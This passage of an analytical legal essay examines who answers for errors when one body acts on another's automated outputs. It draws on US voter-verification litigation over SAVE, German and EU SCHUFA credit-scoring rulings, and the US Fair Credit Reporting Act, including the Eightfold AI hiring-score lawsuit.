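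The citizenship data needed checking. The Social Security Administration records an immigrant as a noncitizen when it issues a number, but does not consistently update the record after the person naturalizes, according to the League of Women Voters' summary of the case. The court found that the agencies knew their citizenship data was unreliable.

In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 registered voters as potential noncitizens. Counties later confirmed that at least 578 of them, or 21%, were citizens, as Knutson (2026) reports in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*, citing state figures. The true share could be higher, because some voters who never answered may also be citizens. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager, got a letter telling him to prove his citizenship. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump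 data system to verify voters is unlawful*, reports that he did not respond in time and lost his registration. He renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and got back on the roll.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set the new SAVE aside in June 2026, finding that it violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the law on administrative procedure. An appeals court refused to suspend her order. Judge Gregory Katsas disagreed, stressing that the program was important and that Congress had mandated it for eligibility decisions, Law & Crime reported. On 25 September, the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting. States can therefore use the system until the appeal ends.

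Courts have divided over other transfers. In August the Supreme Court let Homeland Security go ahead with compiling a "Citizenship List" of voters for each state (JURIST, *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order*, 2026). In October a federal court in New York ruled that the government's personnel office broke the law when it disclosed millions of employees' records to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, but the court has yet to decide on a remedy (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026).

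An appeals court upheld an injunction in a case about mass transfers of tax data to immigration enforcement, according to Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*. In another case, covered in Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*, a judge let the health department share aid recipients' data with Homeland Security and other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm. These cases mainly concern whether one agency may give records to another, and they leave open what the recipient must check before acting on them.

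### What the federal AI inventories leave out

The federal government's AI inventories, in which agencies list and describe their uses of AI, are one place to look for outputs that pass between agencies. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, as the total grew from 710 to 3,611. They found that the forms rarely included questions about who acts on an output or what expertise they have. In 2024 agencies had to report whether an AI system could act without direct human involvement, but OMB dropped that question in 2025.

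The 2025 forms covered training only for system operators, and only in deployed uses that agencies classified as "high-impact". Agencies reported established training in 18.1% of these entries. A higher figure would still reveal little about second-hand outputs, because a trained operator in one agency may send results to an untrained caseworker in another.

Agencies can also avoid the questions by classifying a use as not high-impact. They can do this even for some uses that the government presumes to be high-impact, if they give a reason. In all 32 of its entries of this kind, the Justice Department used the same sentence to state, in effect, that the output is not "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. Whether that is true depends on how the people making the decisions use the output. If they work for another agency, the official who fills in the form may not know.

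Das and colleagues read the agencies' public descriptions but did not observe the offices, so some agencies may check outputs more carefully than they report. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in Canada, where the register of 409 federal systems obscures the human discretion and training needed to run them. An agency that only receives another's AI output presumably has no AI use of its own to list in such a register. A matching agreement under the 1988 Act is far more informative because it identifies both agencies and sets out how they will verify the results.

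### Whether a receiving agency has the means to check

The 1988 Act requires agencies to verify facts about a person, which is much easier than auditing software. This matters because a receiving agency can't inspect a system it does not run, and it may have few staff to spare. An unemployment office, for example, can call an employer without knowing how the database compares names.

Checking flagged records can also take little work. By April 2026 officials had run more than 60 million voters through SAVE, and it had flagged 21,000, about one in 2,900. Texas averaged fewer than 11 flagged voters per county. Sometimes proof of citizenship was already on file. The Washington Times (2026) reports testimony that a quarter of the voters flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship.

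Texas gave people notice and time to respond. But an office that treats silence as confirmation has verified nothing, since people miss letters, move house or can't find a document in time. Robodebt relied on silence in the same way. This is why the order of steps in the 1988 Act matters. The agency must confirm the facts itself, even when someone misses a deadline.

Verification costs money, and agencies adopt automated matching largely to save it. The cost-benefit analysis that the Act already requires is the sensible place to weigh that expense. If a match is worth running only when nobody checks the hits, its apparent savings come partly from people who owe nothing.

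Some checks don't catch errors, however. A state that queried Social Security again about a flagged voter would get the same outdated entry, and automation bias can turn even a good procedure into a formality. Checking can also take too long in an emergency, and the Act lets an agency act first when waiting might endanger public health or safety.

The objection applies most strongly to scores. An agency that finds no independent evidence of fraud can leave the person's benefits in place, though some fraud will then go unpunished. But a bank must approve or refuse a loan before it can confirm whether the applicant will default, and only the credit agency can show that the model behind the score is sound.

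## The case for making the source answerable: credit scores in Europe

The case for making the source answerable is strongest for credit scores. Lenders have no practical way to check the scores they buy, because they would need the credit agency's records on millions of other borrowers and the method the agency applied to them. The agency has both, so it can explain a result, and when it fixes a faulty model, everyone the model scores benefits.

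The size of these agencies strengthens the argument. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, says it stores data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, cites that figure and points out that people regularly face a credit check just to open a current account or get a phone contract. If SCHUFA records a stranger's debt under someone's name, that person may be refused by five lenders, each of which thinks it reached its own conclusion.

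### A refused loan

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

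These rules clearly cover a bank whose computer turns down loans by itself. It is harder to say who has made an automated decision when one company's computer calculates a score and another company refuses the loan.

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

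The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether SCHUFA's calculation could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that it could, under a condition, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

### Why the Court treated a score as a decision

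Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU examined these conditions in turn.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

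Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It counts as profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person from their data. Because the Court treated the score as the decision, the automation at the agency was enough. A bank clerk's signature on the refusal letter therefore does not take the case outside Article 22, though the clerk's actions may still affect whether the score mattered.

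Whether the effect was significant depended on what the lender did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding and held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the third party receiving it "draws strongly" on it when starting, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

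The Court's practical reason for reading the law so broadly was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might owe the person an explanation but could not give one, because it generally does not know how the agency reached the score. The AI Act's right to an explanation may leave the same gap.

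Because Article 22 is a prohibition, a credit agency cannot lawfully calculate a decisive score unless an exception applies, even if the person never complains. A country can create an exception by law, but the law must include safeguards such as sound statistical methods, measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and the right to have a person at the agency review the case. Germany's provision, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, regulated only the use of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise an agency to create them.

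### What the agency has to explain

A second case settled how much the person can learn. An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post on the case. So the refusal was hard to understand even for someone who knew the score.

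In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must briefly and clearly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. It need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. If it claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

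Two months later the regional court in Bayreuth, Bavaria, applied this standard in an order against SCHUFA. Its ruling, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), required SCHUFA to tell a woman, for each item of data it had used, what her score would have been without that item.

Suppose a man is told that his credit score is 62 out of 100, and that it would have been 81 without a late phone bill from last year and 64 without his newest credit card. He now knows that the phone bill lowered his score most, and if he paid it on time, he knows which entry to dispute.

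Leaving out one item at a time can mislead when several items have the same effect on the score. If the man applied for four loans in a month, removing any one of them might change nothing, because the other three already put him in a high-risk group. Removing all four might raise his score to 70. The judge therefore ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that had no effect individually and give the score without the whole group.

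This sort of explanation is far more useful to the man than the formula would be, and much less useful to a competitor. But it shows only how the model scored him, not whether people with late phone bills default more often, so he can use it to find an error in his data but not in the model.

### German courts divide over "decisive"

The CJEU had left national courts to decide whether a lender draws strongly on a score. German courts mostly asked whether the score was *maßgeblich*, or decisive. That word is hard to apply because its dictionary synonyms range from "weighty" to "definitive", and a factor can be weighty without being definitive. *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial*, an undated comment in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, mocked the difficulty by listing the synonyms.

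The woman in Bayreuth had applied to several lenders in 2022 and 2023, mostly for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused her. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove its score had been decisive in each refusal, and that its contracts barred customers from processing the score further by automated means.

LG Bayreuth instead presumed that the score had been decisive, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. Lenders pay for SCHUFA's scores, and SCHUFA itself stressed its central role in the credit business. The judge thought it would be highly unusual for a lender in largely automated, high-volume business to look again at an applicant with a poor score. For major loans, though, a lender might well treat even a favourable SCHUFA report as one criterion among several.

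The woman still had to show that particular companies had received a score and turned her down. The judge went through the list with her and left out the enquiries she could not connect to a refusal. SCHUFA said it did not know about the refusals. The judge doubted that this was acceptable, since the lenders were SCHUFA's own customers and it could have asked them. The court awarded her €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, but noted that she might well have got no loans even if SCHUFA had followed the rules.

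Other trial courts had sided with consumers. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the case law, describes a 2024 judgment in which a Leipzig court held that even an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. A court in Bamberg inferred decisive influence from bank letters and the score's commercial use, and awarded €1,000.

The higher regional courts, which hear appeals, mostly ruled the other way. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) concerned a man to whom SCHUFA had given a 1.93% chance of meeting his obligations in one calculation and 3.92% in another. He had two recorded payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. SCHUFA said that, for the refusals he relied on most, it had sent the lenders these facts but no score.

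The judges held that the man had to prove that a score had been decisive, and they doubted that scores usually are. A lender must also consider income and assets, which SCHUFA does not know, and a bank that can see two actual defaults will give them more weight than a statistical estimate. The judges also held that an abstract risk of some customer relying too heavily on the scores was not enough, because an agency can never rule that out and the CJEU's test would then exclude almost nothing.

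They also did not think the agency should have to explain how lenders decide. In their view, SCHUFA knew as little about its customers' procedures as the man did. Its contracts forbade customers to rely solely on the score, and it could trust them to comply until it had reason for doubt. The man still had protection because Article 22 also binds the lender.

Both courts applied the same CJEU test, but they disagreed mainly about who should lose when neither the applicant nor the agency has shown how the lender decided. LG Bayreuth has the stronger argument. SCHUFA may not know how a bank makes its decisions, but its contract with the bank lets it require an answer, whereas a rejected applicant can only write to the bank and ask for one.

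### The Federal Court of Justice's presumption

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four parallel cases on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case. A man asked SCHUFA for his data in 2023 and received a table of the scores it had sent out over twelve months, with ratings for types of data such as past payment problems or length of credit history. The scores sent to one bank put his chance of meeting his obligations at anywhere from 2.13% to 22.43%. There may have been a sound reason for this, since SCHUFA varies scores by industry and type of transaction, but the letter did not give one.

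The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more about how it weighted its criteria, and had thought it irrelevant whether a score had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and sent the cases back to Dresden. It accepted that calculating the score was an automated decision, but held that a person has a right to an explanation of the method only if a third party used a transmitted score as a decisive basis for entering into, performing or ending a contract. SCHUFA says it calculates one figure, the "basic score", only for the person's own information and never sends it to lenders. If that is true, the right does not cover it.

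The court then made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. The applicant must show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an adverse decision about a contract around the same time. If so, the court presumes that the score was decisive unless the agency casts doubt on this. It reasoned that a right under EU law must be enforceable in practice, and that this one would not be if an outsider had to prove what happened inside a bank.

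In doing so, the court expressly departed from the rulings of six higher regional courts, including Nuremberg's. Banks have a statutory duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court held that this duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

The court also found that a list of data types with ratings from "++" to "--" is not a sufficient explanation. The agency must explain how it arrives at the ratings and weights the types of data against each other, and it must address obvious puzzles such as widely different scores. It cannot avoid this duty with a blanket appeal to trade secrecy.

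### Two lenders

The effect of the presumption depends on how a lender uses the score. Suppose two lenders ask SCHUFA for a score on every applicant, and each has 100 applicants with poor scores. One offers small instalment loans online and nearly always follows the score. The other offers mortgages, and its staff weigh the score alongside payslips, savings, existing debts and the value of the house.

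One could test whether the score was decisive for a particular person by rerunning the decision with a good score and everything else unchanged. The invented figures below illustrate what might happen.

| | Lender that follows the score | Lender that weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a poor score | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 97 | 60 |
| Refused, but accepted if the score had been good | 95 | 15 |
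| Refusals in which the score made the difference | 98% | 25% |

All 157 refusals come soon after SCHUFA sent a score, so the presumption covers all of them. It is right about nearly all the applicants the online lender refused and wrong about three quarters of those the mortgage bank refused. Timing does not distinguish the two lenders, because lenders normally ask for a score before they decide. The presumption is therefore better understood as a rule about who must produce the evidence. SCHUFA can ask the mortgage bank for its files, which show that 45 applicants earned too little or owed too much.

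That arrangement seems fair, provided the bank cooperates. SCHUFA could require cooperation in its contracts, much as US source agencies must cut off recipients that do not verify matches. Losing would also probably do SCHUFA little harm when the applicant only wants an explanation, since it would have to explain some scores that turned out not to matter.

The 15 people at the mortgage bank are the hardest to classify. The bank does not generally draw strongly on scores, so they may fall outside the CJEU's test as the judges in Wiesbaden and Luxembourg framed it, even though each of them could have bought a house with a better score. The Federal Court of Justice looks at the individual refusal, which makes it easier to include them, but a small factor that tips a close decision is not obviously "decisive". A more sensible test is whether a better score would have changed the outcome for that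 person, because those are the people an explanation can help.

A lender's description of its process should not decide whether Article 22 applies. If the mortgage bank looks at payslips only when the score clears a minimum, it treats everyone below that minimum as the online lender would. The online lender could also hire someone to approve each refusal. OLG Nürnberg said that a person who merely adopts the computer's recommendation does not count, and that the reviewer needs the information and competence to take responsibility for the decision. But it also accepted a review limited to picking out implausible results. Under that standard, a lender might avoid Article 22 by having a clerk reverse the refusals of three applicants in 100, even though the score would still determine nearly every outcome.

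The effect of the decision matters too. OLG Nürnberg did not consider price differences or limits on how a customer can pay to be significant effects. If the mortgage bank accepted all 100 applicants but charged those with poor scores an extra percentage point of interest, those applicants would pay thousands of euros more and might have no right to learn why.

Even where the rule works perfectly, an applicant who gets an explanation from SCHUFA and proves that an entry is wrong can have the score corrected, but only the lender can reopen the application. Where a lender uses the score as a knock-out criterion, PayTechLaw advises it to inform applicants clearly, offer them a way to complain and add information, and document how much weight the score had. PayTechLaw also found that people had until then sued only SCHUFA, not the lenders that turned them down.

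### SCHUFA's case and its critics

SCHUFA has some grounds for objecting to answering for its customers' decisions. A lender can ignore a score, and an agency that must answer for every refusal may end up explaining decisions it neither made nor knew about. The agency also has a legitimate interest in protecting its model, and lenders have a legitimate interest in learning about bad debts before they lend.

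The contract clause forbidding lenders to rely on the score alone is the weak part of the defence, because it doesn't prove that lenders keep that promise. The Federal Court of Justice made the same point about banks' statutory duty to assess applicants themselves, and its reasoning seems to apply equally to a contract.

SCHUFA presented the October rulings as a success because the court had set aside judgments against it. In a sense SCHUFA was right, since it does not have to provide any further information for now, as mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) notes. The man in the lead case must first show in Dresden that a score contributed to a refusal.

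Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects to that requirement but welcomes the presumption. She argues that banks and SCHUFA pointed to each other for decades, and that the presumption ends this. But people who only want to know how the agency judges them must now wait until a loan falls through or a flat goes to someone else. In her view, this reduces the right to information to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

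The requirement is narrower than it may sound. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants had already received their stored data and the scores that SCHUFA had sent out. A person can therefore look for a wrong entry before applying anywhere, but cannot demand an explanation of how the entries count toward the score. Hubrig's complaint has force, because that explanation would be most valuable to someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and still has time to change something.

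Three weeks before the rulings, Janal (2026) made a broader criticism in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, arguing that German civil courts had mostly carried on as before and failed to make EU law effective. The Federal Court of Justice then based its presumption on the principle of effectiveness, which she had accused the lower courts of neglecting. She also pointed to France, where private agencies may not collect data on consumers at all. Making a source explain its scores assumes that it should be producing them, and the French example calls that assumption into question.

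The explanation duty also does not cover whether the scoring model is sound, a question only the source can answer. The claimants wanted SCHUFA to explain how meaningful their scores were, but the Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives individuals no right to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. This is reasonable for individual requests, since a single applicant can do little with validation statistics. But it means that a data protection authority or another public body has to test whether the model works.

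Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been gradually replacing the scoring system that these cases concerned with a score based on twelve criteria, which it describes as more transparent. By June, vzbv was already collecting complaints about whether people could understand the new score. The October rulings should also apply to the new score, because they interpret the GDPR and not the old formula.

### A new legal basis for scoring

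German lawmakers responded to the SCHUFA judgment by replacing section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act with a new section 37a, in force since 20 November 2026. An earlier bill had lapsed when the previous parliament ended. According to an expert statement to the Bundestag on that bill, lawmakers wrote the new section as an exception to the ban in Article 22 because the GDPR does not let countries write their own rules on scoring in general, but does let them authorise automated decisions.

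Under the new rules, credit scores may no longer be based on a person's age, sex, name, account movements or address, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). The rules also limit when agencies may count unpaid debts. Section 31 had allowed address data if other data were also used and the person had been notified. In its comments on the draft, Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected to the total ban on address data and argued that the bill failed to give companies the legal certainty it was meant to provide after the SCHUFA judgment.

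Germany's data protection authorities tried to settle part of that uncertainty on 26 November. Their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, stated in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that section 37a lifts the ban on automated decisions but does not permit anyone to process personal data. An agency still needs one of the GDPR's general grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's. Where a score does not lead to an automated decision, Article 22 does not forbid it and section 37a does not apply directly. But the authorities still want companies that rely on a legitimate interest to consider the reasoning behind section 37a's lists of restricted data.

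The strict list therefore binds scores for the online lender but only guides scores for the mortgage bank. To treat them differently, SCHUFA would have to know which kind of lender it was supplying. Since it can't be sure, it has good reason to apply the strict list to both, so a rule that formally covers only decisive scores will probably shape the others too. A duty on the recipient would lack this advantage, because each lender would have to work out separately whether a score it had bought was based on forbidden data.

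The authorities adopted a second decision on the same day, about online shops. Some shops ask a credit agency about a customer before the customer has chosen how to pay, then hide the option to pay later if the result is poor. The customer sees fewer payment methods and does not know that anyone ran a check. The blog post *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026) explains that the authorities consider this generally unlawful. A shop may normally check only after the customer picks a method that carries a risk of non-payment. Agencies should design their products so that unlawful enquiries do not arise.

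This covers cases that the Federal Court of Justice's presumption can't, because someone who never learns of a refusal cannot show that it came soon after a score. The instruction to agencies also goes further than a duty to explain, because it makes the source partly responsible for how its customers ask for scores.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, and German authorities were still applying the existing Article 22 in late November 2026.

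The change would mainly help the online lender, which could more easily justify its own automatic refusals. It is less clear whether SCHUFA could use the contract exception, because the applicant's contract would be with the lender. LG Bayreuth refused to apply the exception for that reason. The right to an explanation would probably survive either way, since the Federal Court of Justice held that it does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

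## The case for splitting duties along the chain: consumer reports in the United States

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 splits responsibility for a purchased report on a person, giving separate duties to the organization that supplies the information, the one that compiles it and the one that acts on it.

The argument for splitting duties is that each party knows something the others do not. A card company knows whether it lent the money. A credit agency knows how it decided that a debt belongs to one Maria Lopez and not another. An employer knows that it is about to reject Lopez, which the other two may never learn.

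Congress passed the Act after hearing what private files contained. Senator William Proxmire described a company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, based largely on conversations with neighbours. Congress also worried about computers, and a speaker in 1970 warned that a person's character might be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine. Both passages appear in the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), in which two job applicants argue that the Act already covers AI hiring scores.

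The Act calls the supplier a furnisher, the compiler a consumer reporting agency and the recipient a user. A consumer report is any communication by such an agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if anyone uses it or expects to use it as a factor in deciding whether that person gets credit, insurance or a job. Because the report only has to be a factor, American courts don't need to ask whether a lender drew strongly on a score, as courts applying the SCHUFA test must.

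| Link | Main duties | Can the person sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Furnisher, such as a card company | Not to report what it knows or has reason to believe is wrong; to investigate when an agency passes on a dispute | Only over the investigation |
| Consumer reporting agency | To follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy"; to show people their files; to investigate disputes | Yes |
| User, such as an employer or lender | To tell the person about an adverse action and name the agency; employers must also get permission first and show the report before refusing | Generally yes over the employer's extra duties, but most courts say no over the notice itself |

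### One refused applicant

Suppose a thief opens a credit card in a woman's name, spends $4,000 and never pays. She later applies for a bookkeeping job at a hospital that checks applicants' credit.

The hospital must first tell the applicant, in a document that deals with nothing else, that it will obtain a report on her, and she must agree. It must also certify to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the rules on refusals, and that it will not use the report to discriminate. The agency may not release the report without that certification. The agency must also leave out most negative items more than seven years old and give the hospital a summary of the applicant's rights.

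The report lists the unpaid card. Before turning her down because of it, the hospital must send her the report and the summary so that she can object. The Act does not specify how long the hospital must then wait, but many employers allow about five working days.

She tells the agency that the debt is not hers. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute to the card company, which must also investigate. If they cannot verify the debt, the agency must delete it. But the hospital doesn't have to wait for the result. If it refuses her in the meantime, it must send her a second notice with the agency's name, address and telephone number, and must explain there that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

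Once the agency deletes the debt, she can ask it to tell any employer that received the report in the past two years. This kind of correction notice was missing in Fargo, but the agency sends it only if she requests it, and only to the recipients she names. By then the hospital may have hired someone else, and the Act does not require it to reconsider her.

Every organization in this example may have obeyed the law. The card company had no reason to doubt the account, the agency's procedures were reasonable and the hospital sent both notices. The Act penalizes carelessness at each link, so when nobody has been careless, the woman bears the loss. Under the Act, she does at least learn where the error came from, whereas Angela Lipps had to find that out through lawyers.

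The last step can be slow if the furnisher stands by its record. Oleksandr Panchenko moved to the United States from Ukraine in April 2023 and found that debts in his name had badly damaged his credit score. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he claims that an identity thief ran up one of the debts on a card from Comenity, which then reported it to all three major credit agencies. He disputed the debt without success, then sued.

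### A lender must give its own reasons

The hospital did not have to tell the applicant that it refused her because of the card debt, but a lender would have had to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal letter or on request. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

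Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not meet its duty to give reasons by telling an applicant that the refusal was based on a credit report, although this does meet the FCRA's requirement. If the lender refused because the report showed late payments, the letter must mention late payments. The FCRA separately requires the lender to disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Under the commentary, that list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons either, because the factors that lowered a score are not necessarily the reasons the lender refused. For example, high card balances may have lowered a man's score the most, while the lender turned him down because his income was too low for the loan.

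The rule requires lenders to explain refusals, which is hard to do with a score alone, so American score sellers include a short list of the factors behind each score. The CJEU made the credit agency explain its score, whereas American law leaves the explanation to the lender, which can decline to buy scores that come without reasons.

This is probably the best feature of the American design, since a duty on the recipient draws information from the source without a regulator inspecting the model. But the lender is repeating the seller's account. If the list only roughly approximates what a complex model did, the letter will give specific but wrong reasons, and neither the lender nor the applicant is likely to notice.

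### How often the files are wrong

The most careful national study of credit reports dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that enforce the FCRA, reported to Congress on 1,001 people. Researchers reviewed each person's reports from the three national credit reporting agencies with them, helped them dispute errors that might affect their credit, and compared their scores before and after the disputes.

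Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) found at least one potentially material error. The agencies changed a report for 206 of them (21% of the sample), and 129 people's scores (13%) changed as a result. The change moved 52 people (5%) into a better credit tier, which can mean a cheaper loan. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and 84 still believed that something in their reports was wrong. Some of them may have been mistaken, but disputes often seem to end without convincing the person who raised them.

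Criminal background checks look worse. In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared official state records for 101 people with two kinds of commercial check, one regulated by the FCRA and one not. The regulated check wrongly listed at least one item for 60% of them, and the unregulated check did so for 50%. Each check left something out for around 90%. The sample was small and consisted of people with records, so these rates don't apply to job applicants in general. They still cast doubt on whether a legal duty to use reasonable procedures produces accurate reports.

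Both studies concern facts in a file, but a score can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. A coding error at a credit agency altered scores and related data sent to third parties between 17 March and 8 April 2022. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a settlement provisionally approved in August 2026 would put $100 million into a fund for about four million people. That is about $25 per person before lawyers' fees, although only people who file a claim will receive a share of the fund.

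The agency was Equifax, and its case shows which duties the Act adds to ordinary law. Maatman, Riley and McCormack, in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, explain that in 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May rejected the plaintiffs' negligence claim because they could not identify a duty of care Equifax owed them, but let their FCRA claim go ahead. Equifax had relied on cases about scores that were misleading but correctly reported. An agency may therefore have to answer for miscalculating its own score, but this does not mean it must show that the formula predicts anything.

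### Eightfold's match score

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. On 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links containing the name of Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software to large employers. She did not get an interview. In January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court on behalf of a proposed class.

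Eightfold gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's own publications, a language model first compares the wording of the job description with that of the applicant's profile. The system then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority, the applicant's likely future job titles and the chance that they would join a company like the one hiring. It also compares the applicant with people who have done the job well. It combines these features into a prediction, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. Employers see a ranked list and, the plaintiffs say, typically review only the people near the top.

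The plaintiffs argue that this score is a consumer report and Eightfold a consumer reporting agency. If so, PayPal should have asked Kistler's permission in a separate document and shown her the report before rejecting her. Eightfold should have obtained PayPal's certification and let her dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs say none of this happened. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of thousands could win a large sum without proving that the score was biased or wrong.

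Eightfold denies that the Act applies. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company's April motion to dismiss describes it as a maker of software that employers build into their own HR systems and use internally to analyse information applicants have provided. In *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026), Kulp reports that a spokesperson said the tool uses only what candidates intentionally share or customers supply, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like."

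The case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) was written, around the start of September, and there are no reports of a ruling since.

### Is the score a consumer report?

The first half of the plaintiffs' argument is fairly strong. A prediction of how well someone would do in a job plausibly bears on their "personal characteristics", and an employer who ranks applicants by it is using it as a factor in hiring. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the tool labels some applicants "team player" or "introvert". According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), courts have at times treated evaluations and predictions as consumer reports, and using an algorithm to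 produce one does not in itself exempt it from the Act.

Eightfold stresses that the Match Score describes the fit between a person and one job, not the person alone. That seems a weak defence, since a credit agency can also tailor a score to one type of loan. *Skiles v. Tesla, Inc.* would help Eightfold more. In that case, the same federal trial court dismissed a claim over a marketing score that Experian had given Tesla about a showroom visitor. The score rested on aggregate data, and the plaintiff had failed to show that it met the definition of a consumer report. But a score that decides whose CV a recruiter opens is much closer to what Congress had in mind.

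It is harder to say whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. The Act defines one as an organization that, for a fee or on a cooperative non-profit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". The Ninth Circuit decided the leading precedent in the western states, *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), on the purpose requirement.

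Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, licenses them software that checks whether a loan meets the company's conditions. Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had sold a previous home for less than they owed on it, which made them ineligible for two years. They waited, then tried to refinance. Three of the eight reports that lenders ran wrongly stated that the couple had been through a foreclosure, which would have excluded them for seven years. The software produced the foreclosure message whenever a credit agency had supplied a particular payment code.

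A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the appeals court reversed by two votes to one. The majority assumed that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information, but held that it did so to tell lenders which loans it would buy, not to supply reports on borrowers. Fannie Mae's intent was the test, even if some lenders inevitably used the result to decide whether to lend at all. Judge Robert Lasnik dissented, arguing that Fannie Mae had taken on the role of a reporting agency by reporting a foreclosure.

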